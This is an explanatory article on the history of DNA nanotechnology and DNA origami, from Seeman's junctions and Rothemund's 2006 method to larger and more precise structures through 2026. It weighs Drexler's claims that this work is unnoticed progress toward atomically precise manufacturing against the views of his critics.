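# DNA Origami, Atomically Precise Manufacturing and the Question of Gradual or Sudden Technological Change

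## DNA as a building material, 1982 to 2012

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing (APM), a technology that nobody has yet built. Programmable machines at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre) would guide molecules into place to build products up to everyday size. The first such machines would need parts that are exact down to the atom but large enough to serve as frames and tools. DNA is a natural candidate for these parts because chemists can make short strands in almost any sequence, and simple rules predict which strands will bind to each other. Drexler's first proposal, in 1981, started from proteins, whose folding was much harder to predict. In *Macroscopic DNA crystals from molecular tensegrity triangles*, the Foresight Institute later counted DNA nanotechnology among "the most promising paths" to general-purpose APM. Drexler co-founded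 the institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology.

### Base pairing and Seeman's idea

A strand of DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each of which carries one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). Two strands wind into a double helix when their bases match, A opposite T and G opposite C. Two hydrogen bonds hold each A–T pair together, and three hold each G–C pair. The strands run in opposite directions. The helix is about 2 nanometres wide, each base pair adds 0.34 nanometres to its length, and it makes a full turn every 10 to 10.5 pairs. These figures come from *Structural DNA Nanotechnology*, a textbook by Seeman, the chemist who founded structural DNA nanotechnology, the field of using DNA as a building material by choosing base sequences that make the strands assemble into a planned shape.

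An ordinary double helix is a poor building material because it is linear, and joining helices end to end only makes a longer line. Corners and networks require branched junctions, where several helices meet. Cells form such junctions briefly when two DNA molecules exchange strands during genetic recombination, and biologists call the four-armed kind a Holliday junction. In 1978 a colleague asked Nadrian Seeman, then at the State University of New York at Albany, to build a physical model of a Holliday junction, and Seeman then began modelling the junction on a computer.

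The branch point of a natural Holliday junction can move. The two helices that meet there have the same sequence, so when a base pair breaks at the branch point, each freed base can pair just as well with an identical partner on the neighbouring arm. This moves the branch point one step without changing the energy. It continues to move at random until it reaches an end, and the junction separates into two ordinary helices. Seeman (2014) recalls in *The Crystallographic Roots of DNA Nanotechnology* that this left him with hypotheses nobody could test. In 1979 he realised he could solve the problem with synthetic strands whose sequences differ from arm to arm. When a pair breaks at the centre of such a junction, the neighbouring arm has no matching base, so the old pair re-forms and the branch point stays where the designer put it.

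Seeman connected junctions with sticky ends, which genetic engineers had used since the early 1970s. A sticky end is the overhang formed when one strand of a helix runs a few bases past the other, and it binds only to a matching overhang. One ending in CACG binds one ending in CGTG, since the strands run in opposite directions. Six bases allow 4,096 sequences, or roughly 2,000 matching pairs, so a designer can specify many separate connections in one mixture. Chemists also know the local structure of each connection in advance, because two matched sticky ends form a stretch of ordinary double helix. Most other forms of molecular recognition lack this advantage. Biologists may know that an antibody binds its target, for example, but need a crystal structure to find out which atoms touch.

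Seeman wanted these connections because he needed a better way to make crystals. A crystallographer works out a molecule's structure by passing X-rays through a crystal, in which vast numbers of copies of the molecule sit in the same orientation. Growing crystals of large biological molecules took trial and error, and in the fourth year of a five-year probationary post Seeman had not crystallised anything of interest. He summed up his prospects as "no crystals, no crystallography, no crystallographer." In September 1980, over a beer in the campus pub, he thought of M. C. Escher's woodcut *Depth*, which shows rows of fish receding in all three dimensions. Each fish, with its head, tail and four fins, resembled a six-armed junction, and the fish were arranged as regularly as molecules in a crystal. Six-armed junctions with suitable sticky ends might therefore assemble themselves into a lattice.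 If the lattice had large enough cavities, each could hold a protein in the same orientation, so the proteins would not have to crystallise on their own.

Seeman's scheme was purely theoretical when he published it in 1982 in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. *DNA...From Blueprint to Brick* (McCray, 2014), a historian's account of the field, attributes much of the delay that followed to the price of materials, since a custom strand of only 10 to 12 nucleotides might cost around $6,000. Seeman learned to make his own. *An immobile nucleic acid junction constructed from oligonucleotides* (Kallenbach, Ma and Seeman, 1983) provided the first proof by reporting a four-armed junction that did not slide.

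### The cube and the crystals

In 1990 Seeman and his graduate student Junghuei Chen made the first closed three-dimensional DNA object, a molecule with the connectivity of a cube, which they published in 1991. Its twelve edges were double helices, each two turns long, and its eight corners were three-armed junctions. A closed loop of DNA ran around each of the six faces and was linked twice with each of its four neighbours. A truncated octahedron followed, with fourteen loops and a mass of about 790,000 daltons (a dalton is one twelfth of the mass of a carbon atom).

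The cube's connectivity was fixed, but the angles at its corners were not, because the arms of a simple junction can swing. Its makers tested the structure by cutting chosen edges with enzymes and checking that the pieces were the linked loops they expected. This confirmed which edge joined which corner but did not establish the shape. *New Motifs In DNA Nanotechnology*, by Seeman, Wang and colleagues, accordingly describes their polyhedra as "topologically specified, rather than geometrically specified." The loose angles mattered even more for lattices. Four identical junctions may close into a square, but if the corners bend, other figures can form too, and a crystal needs the same figure every time.

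The remedy was the double crossover, a unit in which two helices lie side by side and exchange strands at two points. The second connection removes most of the flexibility. Erik Winfree, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), saw in such units a physical version of Wang tiles, mathematical tiles that may touch only where their edge colours match, with sticky ends serving as the colours. Winfree, Liu and colleagues (1998), in *Design and self-assembly of two-dimensional DNA crystals*, built tiles about 2 nanometres thick, 4 wide and 13 or 16 long. They chose sequences so that no run of six bases matched another except where the design required it. They also gave some tiles small raised loops of DNA that would be visible under an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip.

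The loops provided a direct test, because tiles that had joined as planned would produce stripes under the microscope at spacings known in advance. For two-tile patterns, the designed spacings were 25 and 32 nanometres, and the measured spacings were 25 ± 2 and 33 ± 3. For a four-tile pattern, the designed spacing was 64 nanometres and the measured spacing was 66 ± 5. The largest single crystal was about 2 by 8 micrometres and one tile thick, and the team estimated that it contained some 500,000 tiles. However, many sheets were torn or heaped on one another, and small clumps of stray tiles covered the background of every image.

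A designed three-dimensional crystal came in 2009. It used a stiff triangle devised by Chengde Mao, a former student of Seeman's. The triangle's three helices point out of a common plane, so copies joined at their ends fill space. The crystals grew to about a quarter of a millimetre, according to Chemistry World's *DNA triangles have been designed that self-assemble into three-dimensional, macro-sized crystals*. X-rays revealed their structure at a resolution of 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres), fine enough to trace the helices but too coarse to separate neighbouring atoms. This was 29 years after the afternoon in the pub, and Seeman had still not achieved the purpose of the scheme. As late as 2014, he had no good crystals with cavities large enough to hold other large molecules.

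### Rothemund's DNA origami

The crystals repeated one small pattern, but an object whose parts are all different needs many different strands, and the methods of the 1990s required equal amounts of each. If one strand out of a hundred is ten per cent short, at least a tenth of the objects will lack it, and the surplus of the other strands will form fragments. Chemists therefore expected complex structures to need repeated rounds of assembly and purification, with less product left after each.

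Paul Rothemund, also at Caltech, removed the difficulty with a method he called scaffolded DNA origami. *Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns* (Rothemund, 2006) describes how he folded one long strand, the scaffold, into shape with 200 to 250 short strands, the staples. William Shih and colleagues had already folded a 1,700-base strand into an octahedron in 2004. Rothemund's scaffold was the genome of the virus M13mp18, a natural single-stranded loop of 7,249 bases that laboratories can grow in quantity.

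The designer fills the outline of the shape with parallel helices, then routes the scaffold back and forth through all of them. The scaffold provides one strand of each helix. A computer program works out the other strand from the pairing rules and divides it into staples. Most staples are 32 bases long and bind to three adjacent helices: 8 bases to the first, 16 to the second and 8 to the third. Each staple pins two helices together where it crosses between them. Staples can cross only where the twist of the helix brings the strand to face the neighbouring helix, so Rothemund placed the crossings every turn and a half, which he treated as 16 bases. A turn and a half of natural DNA is slightly shorter than that, so the program shifted some crossings by a base or so to reduce the strain.

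Rothemund mixed the scaffold with about a hundred times as much of each staple, heated the mixture to 95 °C to separate accidental pairings, and cooled it to 20 °C in under two hours. As the temperature fell, the staples bound to their matching stretches and drew distant parts of the scaffold together. This is self-assembly, in which parts reach their places by random motion and selective binding. When Rothemund placed the product on mica, the folded shapes stuck to the surface and the spare staples stayed in solution.

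He made six folds and counted a shape as well formed if it had no hole or dent wider than 15 nanometres. The counts were small, and he offered the percentages only as rough estimates.

| Shape | Well formed | Shapes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Square (cut scaffold) | 13% | 45 |
| Rectangle | 90% | 40 |
| Five-pointed star (cut scaffold) | 11% | 70 |
| Five-pointed star (uncut scaffold) | 63% | 43 |
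| Disk with three holes | 70% | 90 |
| Triangle made of three rectangles | under 1% | 199 |
| Triangle made of three trapezoids | 88% | 78 |

The square and the first batch of stars, which formed poorly, used a scaffold that Rothemund had cut open with an enzyme. Stars made from the intact loop did far better, which suggests that the cutting had damaged the strand. In the triangle that formed poorly, only single bonds held the three sides together at the corners. The successful triangle had slanted sides that met along their full width, with staples across the seams.

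Rothemund also used staples to draw patterns. He added a small raised loop to chosen staples, so that each acted as a pixel about 6 nanometres across, and with some 200 pixels he drew words and a map of the western hemisphere. Earlier DNA arrays had 8 to 16 distinct positions. The microscope showed 94 per cent of the pixels that should have been raised. A single preparation yielded about 50 billion copies.

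All this worked although Rothemund ignored the accepted rules. The 1998 team had chosen every sequence to avoid unwanted matches, but he used a viral genome with its natural sequence. His staples were unpurified, a few per cent of them were incomplete, and his measurements of their concentration were off by 10 per cent or more. He deliberately varied the ratio of staples to scaffold to test the limits. Rectangles made with a hundredfold and a ninefold excess of staples looked the same, and a twofold excess was perhaps slightly worse. At 1.5 to 1 the rectangles had holes of up to a tenth of their area, and at 1 to 1 fewer than one structure in a hundred was a rectangle. Every staple had to outnumber the scaffold comfortably, but beyond that the exact proportions made no visible difference.

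The main reason is that staples bind to the scaffold and not to one another. Each scaffold has exactly one site for each staple, and once the sites are full the surplus has nothing to bind to. Rothemund suggested that two further effects help. A complete staple can displace a wrong or shortened one by pairing with the exposed bases beside it and then peeling it away. Each correct staple also brings the scaffold into position for the next and prevents many misfoldings. He did not test these effects separately, but one of his results fits the explanation. He tried to join six triangles into a hexagon using staples that had to link one scaffold to another, so exact proportions should have mattered again. Fewer than 2 per cent of the resulting structures were hexagons.

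### Into three dimensions

Rothemund's shapes were single sheets. In May 2009 Ebbe Andersen and colleagues folded six flat panels from one scaffold into a hollow box, with a lid that DNA "keys" could open. The same month, Douglas, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Self-assembly of DNA into nanoscale three-dimensional shapes*, made blocks and other solid forms measuring 10 to 100 nanometres. They stacked layers of helices, with staples running between the layers as well as along them. Discover's *DNA sculpture and origami* reports that these forms took a week to fold, compared with two hours for Rothemund's sheets, with yields between 7 and 44 per cent.

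Design was also a bottleneck. Rothemund had spent three months writing his program and still did the first steps of each design by hand. He remarked in his supplementary notes that somebody would have to write a better tool if the method caught on. Douglas, Marblestone and colleagues (2009) supplied one, caDNAno, in *Rapid prototyping of 3D DNA-origami shapes with caDNAno*. The user lays out helices on a screen, and the software lists the staple sequences to order. Laboratories could now take up origami without writing their own code.

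### A worked example

The dimensions of a simple sheet follow from the figures already given. Take the whole 7,249-base scaffold and lay it out in 24 parallel helices:

- Each helix has 7,249 ÷ 24, or about 302 base pairs. At 0.34 nanometres per pair, the sheet is about 103 nanometres long.
- Twenty-four helices of 2 nanometres, with 23 gaps of about 1 nanometre between them, make it 71 nanometres wide.
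- Staples of 32 bases must cover 7,249 bases, which takes about 227 of them.

The result is a sheet roughly 100 by 70 nanometres and one helix thick. At about 650 daltons per base pair, its mass is about 4.7 million daltons, six times that of the truncated octahedron.

A real design would be a little smaller, because Rothemund made his helices a whole number of turns long. At 16 bases for every turn and a half, 302 pairs do not make a whole number of turns. The nearest shorter length that does is 288 pairs, or 27 turns. A sheet with helices of that length needs 216 staples and leaves 337 bases of the scaffold unused. For comparison, the rectangle in *A DNA aptamer recognising a malaria protein biomarker* used the same scaffold and 226 staples, and measured about 90 by 60 nanometres.

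### Bonds, positions and manufacture

People who call such an object "atomically precise" may mean that its bonds follow a specification, that its atoms are at exact positions, or that someone can manufacture things with atomic control. By 2012, DNA origami met these three criteria to very different degrees.

DNA origami came closest to atomic precision in its bonds. An atomically precise structure is one whose design specifies every atom's bonds, even if heat keeps the parts moving. A DNA sequence specifies the bonds along each strand, and the origami design specifies which bases pair with each other. Individual copies fell short of the design. If 3 per cent of the staple strands are incomplete, a sheet with 227 staples will contain about seven flawed ones, or fewer if complete staples have displaced some of them.

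Exact positions in space are a stricter requirement than exact bonds. The makers of the 1991 cube had specified every bond but could not say what shape it took. Origami was much stiffer, but its precision was still on the scale of nanometres. Rothemund could only infer that the gap between helices was between 0.9 and 1.2 nanometres, and he measured the distance across two of his pixels as 11.5 ± 0.9 nanometres. Part of that spread came from the microscope, but neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are only about 0.15 nanometres apart. The 2009 crystal did better, at 0.4 nanometres, helped by a repeating lattice that a free-standing origami lacks.

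Manufacturing in Drexler's sense requires positional assembly, in which a machine or probe tip brings each part to its place. Physicists could already move single atoms with scanning probes, but only one at a time, and usually in a high vacuum or extreme cold. Origami needs neither condition because the DNA strands assemble themselves, without a machine to place them. Seeman's laboratory had partly reintroduced machines, with DNA "walkers" and a small assembly line, but the cargo in such work was ready-made particles. Origami was also limited in size because every stretch of scaffold needs its own sequence. Rothemund concluded that structures beyond a certain size would have to combine many origamis or rely on other techniques. The quantity he produced was large in number but small in weight. His 50 billion copies, at about 5 million daltons each, weigh less than half a microgram in total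 and consist entirely of DNA.

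## Drexler's claim of unnoticed progress, 2013

Drexler (1981) published *Molecular engineering*, his route from biological molecules to manufacturing, in September 1981, the year before Seeman's first paper on DNA lattices. He chose proteins as the starting material because cells already use them as machine parts. Proteins serve as cables, pumps and rotary motors, and the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 protein molecules. Engineers who could design new proteins could therefore build molecular machines to their own plans. Some of these machines would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions while bonds formed, which is positional assembly at the scale of single molecules.

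In 1981 nobody could predict a natural protein's fold from its amino acid sequence. Drexler argued that designers have an easier task than scientists because they can choose only proteins that fold predictably. Natural proteins are hard to predict because evolution keeps any protein that works, even a barely stable one. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 kinds available for each position, has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ good sequences would remain. So good sequences plausibly exist, but a random search would not find one at those odds. Drexler expected designers to find them by placing charged groups, water-repelling groups and cross-links where they would stabilise the intended fold.

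Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, which limits what they can make. Drexler therefore proposed using them to build a second generation of compact, strongly bonded machines that could work at low pressure or extreme temperatures. He argued that a sceptic would have to maintain that protein design will stay infeasible, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. If protein design failed, his fallback was "an alternative polymer system with predictable coiling." He did not name one, but DNA later fit the description.

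### Drexler's account of the missing progress

*Radical Abundance* (2013) kept this route and also explained why so few people could see any progress along it. The argument falls in chapters 12 to 14, which the contents list at Barnes & Noble gives as "Today's Technologies of Atomic Precision", "A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Future…" and "How to Accelerate Progress". Reviewers have quoted its main claims, and *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013), a policy report, makes much the same case in more technical detail.

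Drexler's argument starts from real advances in chemistry and molecular biology. Drexler and Pamlin called engineered proteins and DNA the most intricate atomically precise structures yet made, and dated the breakthrough in DNA to 2006, the year of Rothemund's paper. They illustrated their report with a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. One DNA origami is about that size, since a base pair has roughly 65 atoms and Rothemund's scaffold has 7,249 bases. The blurb of *Radical Abundance*, reproduced in *Short works*, mentions prototype "circuit boards built of millions of precisely arranged atoms."

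Atom counts make the designer's control look greater than it was. Rothemund used a viral scaffold, so he could choose only its path and what to attach at about 200 sites, which is far less control than choosing half a million atoms freely. One reviewer, in the blog archive *Molecular Assemblers (Advanced Nanotech)*, believed that the DNA structures were as complex as Drexler hinted but complained that the book documented this badly. The reviewer wrote that a reader with no other source might suspect that the structures were simpler and full of redundancy.

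Drexler blamed American research policy for hiding these advances. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had popularised the word "nanotechnology" for construction with atomic precision, and in 2000 President Clinton and Congress agreed to fund a National Nanotechnology Initiative. The initiative's early plan, as quoted in an August 2013 review by Fourmilab, described the essence of the field as "the ability to work at the molecular level, atom by atom." The initiative then defined the field by size, covering anything with features of 1 to 100 nanometres, including irregular particles of tens of millions of atoms. Drexler and Pamlin also accused leading supporters of this broad definition of publicising an impossible version of APM to attack it.

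The change of definition explains only part of the confusion. Chemists and Drexler already disagreed about the word "nanotechnology" a decade before the funding arrived. Whole Earth Review (1990) contrasted Rick Danheiser, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used it for synthetic organic chemistry, with Drexler, who meant a future technology of self-replicating microscopic robots. Drexler had himself spread the image of tiny robots that he later found unhelpful, as the blog post *Book Review* points out, and he does not admit this in *Radical Abundance*. By September 2013 he had given up on the word, telling the University of Groningen (2013) that it was "too broad and flexible."

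In Drexler's account, the new definition misled people who wanted to follow progress in APM. They looked at research labelled nanotechnology and found coatings, particles and other nanoscale materials, while the relevant work was in chemistry and molecular biology journals. As an example, Drexler and Pamlin cited China's fifteen-year science plan, which listed nanotechnology and protein science as separate "megaprojects" although the two overlap.

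Better observation alone would not produce the technology, because a working system needs parts that fit together. A chemist who develops a new catalyst has no reason to make it compatible with somebody else's DNA framework. Drexler and Pamlin used the semiconductor industry as their model, since its research managers plan each component around the others expected in the same generation. They conceded that uncoordinated research would eventually produce the technology, but argued that coordination would make the work faster and cheaper.

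Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, argued instead that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. He gave this view to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that examined APM in 2015. Open Philanthropy found that the American initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion that year, but that nobody was running a focused programme on APM. No government had tried the coordinated effort that Drexler believed would work, so his diagnosis remained untested.

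### From soft parts to stiff ones

Drexler's route starts with molecules that biology already provides and gradually makes them more like machinery (*Nanotechnology's spring*, Works in Progress, 2022). Drexler and Pamlin divided this route into four levels.

| Level | Means of production | State in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical synthesis, biotechnology, nanomaterials, chip lithography | Large industries |
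| 2 | Self-assembly of DNA and proteins; moving atoms with probe tips | Early laboratory methods |
| 3 | Artificial machines that join molecules under programmed control | Not built |
| 4 | Arrays of such machines, with further stages that assemble their output into large products | Not built |

DNA origami belongs to level 2, where it serves as a framework for holding other components, which could be proteins, metal particles or catalysts. The framework offers hundreds of distinct "sockets", each a stretch of DNA sequence, and a component with the matching strand attaches to one of them. Flexible DNA strands are poorly suited to precise work, so Drexler and Pamlin suggested zinc-finger proteins, which engineers can tailor to bind a chosen sequence and which would hold a component more stiffly. Protein structures can match the mechanical properties of engineering plastics such as epoxy.

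The step to level 3 would be to build a device comparable to the ribosome, which adds building blocks to a chain one at a time in a programmed order. *Radical Abundance* proposed starting with large blocks that align themselves, simple motions and ordinary reactions in water. This would produce polymers that are stiffer because they have more cross-links. Engineers would use these polymers to build better machines, which could handle smaller blocks and place them more precisely. Guided motion would gradually replace self-assembly.

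Stiffness matters because heat keeps every part moving. In a simple model, a part is attached to a spring of stiffness *k*, and its typical displacement in any one direction is √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*). The thermal energy *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* called for positioning to about 0.1 nanometres, and a typical displacement of that size requires a stiffness of about 0.4 newtons per metre. Reducing the displacement tenfold requires a hundred times the stiffness. A machine with a low error rate needs a wide margin, because heat sometimes moves a part several times the typical distance.

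This is why the route begins with large, self-aligning blocks. A soft machine only has to bring such a block close enough for its surfaces to guide it into place, whereas a single reactive atom does not align itself. In a presentation to a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) still listed structural DNA among the available building blocks, along with engineered proteins and the products of organic synthesis. He added that machines must be rigid enough to restrain thermal motion, and reactions fast enough to keep placement failures rare.

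Level 2 also had problems in 2013. Drexler and Pamlin acknowledged that more than 10 per cent of DNA frameworks about 100 nanometres across typically had defects visible under an atomic force microscope. They thought production could in principle reach kilograms, more than two billion times the output of one of Rothemund's preparations.

### How little-noticed was it?

"Little-noticed" is wrong as a claim about scientific fame. *Nature* put Rothemund's 2006 paper on its cover. In 2010 Seeman shared the Kavli Prize in nanoscience with Don Eigler, the IBM physicist who had arranged single atoms with a scanning probe. General readers could also learn about the field from *Gene machines*, a feature on Seeman's and Rothemund's work that *Prospect* published in June 2013, within weeks of Drexler's book.

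The Kavli Prize also counts against a milder version of the claim. Drexler and Pamlin wrote that people often neglected the biomolecular sciences "as contributors to nanotechnology", but the founder of DNA nanotechnology had won the prize, one of the most prestigious in nanoscience, three years earlier.

People who already hoped for APM had also noticed this work. Seeman's group, including Mueller and Fu, presented its DNA structures at a Foresight Institute conference on molecular nanotechnology in the 1990s. The institute gave Rothemund and Winfree its Feynman Prize in 2006. That year, *Molecular Assemblers (Advanced Nanotech)* judged that origami alone made it an unusually good year for molecular nanotechnology, then added news that Seeman's laboratory had also fitted robotic arms into DNA arrays. The Foresight Institute later admitted that it could cover only a small part of the research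 on DNA origami because there was so much of it.

Outside this circle, few people treated DNA origami as a step toward a new kind of manufacturing. Seeman had wanted crystals for X-ray work. The Rothemund Lab's *DNA origami* page gives the aim as smaller, faster computers and other devices. The survey article *DNA origami* reports that, a decade after the method appeared, specialists in DNA nanotechnology used it widely but materials scientists and device physicists had not yet widely adopted it. Rothemund did connect it with the larger idea. In a conversation for the Kavli Foundation's *DNA Origami*, he recalled a scene from *The Diamond Age*, a Neal Stephenson novel set in a world where Drexler is a hero. In the scene, a character designs nanomachines on a computer. Rothemund described his career as "helping to make that vision real."

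Drexler's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Scientists celebrated the work, but most had other uses in mind and did not judge it as progress toward APM. Whether they missed something depends on how far the work had advanced toward APM, and Drexler later wrote of "40 years of disappointing progress" in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*.

### Objections to the goal itself

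If APM is impossible, DNA origami cannot be a step toward it. APM's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who co-discovered the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he objected that a molecular assembler would need fingers to control the atoms it was placing. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried.

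Drexler answered that he was not proposing such fingers. In his designs, a machine brings reactive molecules together in the right position, and they then bond chemically, much as they do in an enzyme. He told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and he had elsewhere called building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularisation. But the more extravagant version came from Drexler's own *Engines of Creation*, not from Smalley. The book had promised assemblers that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist."

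A 1999 experiment supports the basic principle of positional chemistry. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used a scanning tunnelling microscope to move a single carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom on a silver crystal, then applied a voltage to bond them. The microscope's tip could pick up and release a molecule, at least in this case. Manufacturing would need a large set of such reactions, all running quickly and with very few errors. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed considered the published exchange between Smalley and Drexler conclusive.

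Other critics ask why anyone would need positional machines when molecules can assemble themselves. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* describes a rotary motor that assembles itself in the crowded interior of a cell. The motor is 26 nanometres across, has 175 protein subunits and turns several hundred times a second. The same writer, reviewing *Nanosystems* for *Nature*, had accused Drexler of "proposing to do the hard way" what a little chemical ingenuity might achieve sooner. This objection is weaker against a route that begins with self-assembly, but it still applies to the later levels. For those, Drexler answers that guided placement does not require each part to have a surface that fits only its neighbour, and that it gives access to strongly bonded materials such as ceramics and metals.

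Official reviews did not settle the matter. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society said it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. But its report covered the subject in parts of two pages, and Open Philanthropy thought it mostly addressed the older idea of mobile assemblers.

The US National Research Council examined the question more closely in 2006 at Congress's request, though it too spent only four pages on it. The committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, concluding that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." Part of the difficulty was that Drexler was analysing machines nobody could yet build, which is neither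 ordinary science nor ordinary engineering. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect his abstract models to laboratory results.

Open Philanthropy made the clearest distinction between DNA origami and APM. It classed origami as nanotechnology but not as APM, because the method does not allow programmable manufacturing of objects at everyday scale. It nevertheless listed DNA nanotechnology as a "soft" pathway to APM. The "hard" pathway moves individual atoms with probe microscopes. Three of its five interviewees thought the soft pathway more promising: Drexler, Jones and Adam Marblestone, who had helped to write the origami design program caDNAno. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the hard one. Jones, however, doubted that engineers could develop hard machines from soft ones. Drexler had found that position difficult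 to maintain in 1981, but by 2015 nobody had refuted it by building such a machine.

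## What was built from 2013 to 2026

Most of the progress since 2013 has been at the second of Drexler and Pamlin's four levels, which covers self-assembly of DNA and proteins and moving atoms with probe tips. DNA structures became hundreds of times heavier and somewhat more precise. AI made it far easier to design proteins, Drexler's original choice of material. One company began bonding carbon to silicon by mechanical placement.

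### Size

Making an object too large for one scaffold requires joining several origamis, which had worked poorly when Rothemund tried to make a hexagon. In December 2017, *Nature* published better methods from three groups, led by Lulu Qian, Peng Yin and Hendrik Dietz. Chemistry World's *DNA origami makes it big* calls the methods complementary.

Qian's group at Caltech joined square origami tiles in stages, four into a larger square and then four of those into an even larger one. The finished surface had 8,704 pixels, enough for a recognisable Mona Lisa. Yin's group at Harvard built a solid block without a scaffold, using about 10,000 different "bricks", each a strand of 52 bases. The group could create a cavity shaped like a teddy bear by leaving out chosen bricks.

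The heaviest objects came from Dietz's group at the Technical University of Munich. Wagenbauer, Sigl and Dietz (2017), in *Gigadalton-scale shape-programmable DNA assemblies*, folded wedge-shaped origamis whose angle determined how many would fit around a ring. Growth stopped when the ring closed. The assembly ran close to equilibrium, so misplaced pieces could detach and bind again. One product was a dodecahedron of 1.2 billion daltons, which Dietz thought was the heaviest DNA structure yet made, according to Nano Magazine's *DNA origami hits the big time* (2017).

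In 2021, William Shih's group at Harvard took a different approach called crisscross assembly. Its parts are long, thin "slats" that cross one another like the strips of a woven mat, with a weak bond at each crossing. A slat stays in place if it lies across a whole row of others but soon falls off if it touches only one or two, so growth needs a seed to supply the first row. The first slats were single strands, and they formed ribbons several micrometres long. The group later used whole origamis as slats. *Multi-micron crisscross structures grown from DNA-origami slats* (Wintersinger et al., 2023) reported sheets about 2 micrometres wide, with more than 1,000 distinct slats and a mass above 5 billion daltons.

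With so many slats in one mixture, the number of possible wrong pairings is enormous. In September, Boettner (2026) reported in *Building big with DNA gets a software upgrade* that the group's design software, #-CAD, addresses this problem and standardises the steps from drawing to fabrication. Shih said that showing something can be done in principle is different from letting many laboratories do it efficiently and with few errors.

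The latest size record came on 25 November 2026, from Petr Šulc's group at Arizona State University. In *Universal 3D nanoscale assembly with DNA polycubes*, Diep, Liu and colleagues (2026) used origami cubes whose faces carry DNA connections that bind only to chosen partners. The largest structure has about 400 cubes, measures more than 500 nanometres across and weighs about 2 billion daltons. It is probably their Menger cube, a fractal full of square holes, because the second stage of that fractal has 20 × 20 = 400 small cubes. The researchers call it the largest three-dimensional noncrystalline structure in DNA nanotechnology, according to ASU News' *ASU scientists create a new way to assemble complex structures* (2026). The record is limited to three-dimensional structures, since the flat crisscross sheets of 2023 were more than twice as heavy.

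Šulc's group starts with the target shape and computes the smallest set of cube types that will build it and nothing else. The idea goes back to a simulation study, *Designing the self-assembly of arbitrary shapes using minimal complexity building blocks* (2022), in which the simplest kit assembled better than more complicated ones. However, if a small kit uses the same type of cube in many positions, a designer cannot attach a component to just one of them. In *Fully addressable designer superstructures assembled from one single modular DNA origami*, Weck and Heuer-Jungemann (2025) kept every position distinct by designing one origami with interchangeable parts, which gives more than 50,000 variants at low cost.

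DNA origami structures have grown more slowly since 2017. The dodecahedron built that year was about 255 times heavier than a flat origami of 2006, but the heaviest three-dimensional structure built in the next nine years was only 1.7 times heavier than the dodecahedron. Including flat crisscross sheets, the increase since 2017 is a little over fourfold. The Arizona State abstract does not report how often 400 cubes assemble correctly.

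### Precision

Funke and Dietz (2016) achieved the most precise positioning yet with DNA origami in *Placing molecules with Bohr radius resolution using DNA origami*. They made a hinge from two stiff origami arms and set its angle with a helix that bridged them. Swapping in a helix one base pair longer or shorter opened or closed the hinge slightly. Molecules attached near the pivot moved by much less than the change in the helix's length, just as a door moves less near its hinges than at its handle. They could set the average distance between two molecules at 123 values from 1.5 to 9 nanometres. The smallest step was 0.04 nanometres, less than the radius of a hydrogen atom.

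That figure describes the average position, but heat kept the distance fluctuating by about 0.5 nanometres either way, more than ten times the smallest step. In the spring model used earlier for Drexler's machines, this fluctuation corresponds to a stiffness of about 0.016 newtons per metre. *Nanosystems* called for a fluctuation of 0.1 nanometres, which would require a device about 25 times stiffer. Funke and Dietz estimated that their device's fluctuations were within a factor of two or three of those in natural proteins, though it was still much less rigid than the materials used in a machine shop.

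Origami also depends on its surroundings to keep its shape. *Characterizing the Structure of 3D DNA Origami in a Transmission Electron Microscope* (Ong, Hadlich and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of hollow origami tubes dried on a carbon film. The tubes should have been 20 nanometres wide. They measured 23 with a heavy-metal stain, but without it they partly collapsed and spread to almost 30. The paper also reports a yield of over 90 per cent for single origamis about 100 nanometres long, roughly the same as for Rothemund's best shapes in 2006.

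### Cost and quantity

The short staple strands were the expensive part of DNA origami. Laboratories could grow the scaffold cheaply in virus-infected bacteria, but machines had to synthesise each staple chemically, base by base. In 2017 Dietz and collaborators proposed using viruses to copy the staples too, which would greatly lower the price (ZME Science, 2017).

In *Biotechnological mass production of DNA origami*, Praetorius, Kick and colleagues (2017) joined all the staples into a single long strand that the virus would copy. They separated the staples with short DNA sequences that cut themselves out when zinc is present. After harvesting the long strand, they added zinc, and the strand split into finished staples. They made every strand for a rod-shaped origami this way in a litre-scale bioreactor and obtained visible amounts of the origami, whereas earlier methods had yielded micrograms.

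A comparison of masses shows how far quantity still has to go:

- The 2026 structure weighs 2 billion daltons and an origami of 2006 about 4.7 million, so the new one is about 425 times heavier.
- A gram is 6.02 × 10²³ daltons. Divided by 2 billion, this gives about 300 trillion structures per gram.
- One of Rothemund's preparations yielded 50 billion copies. A gram of the new structures would need 6,000 times that number.

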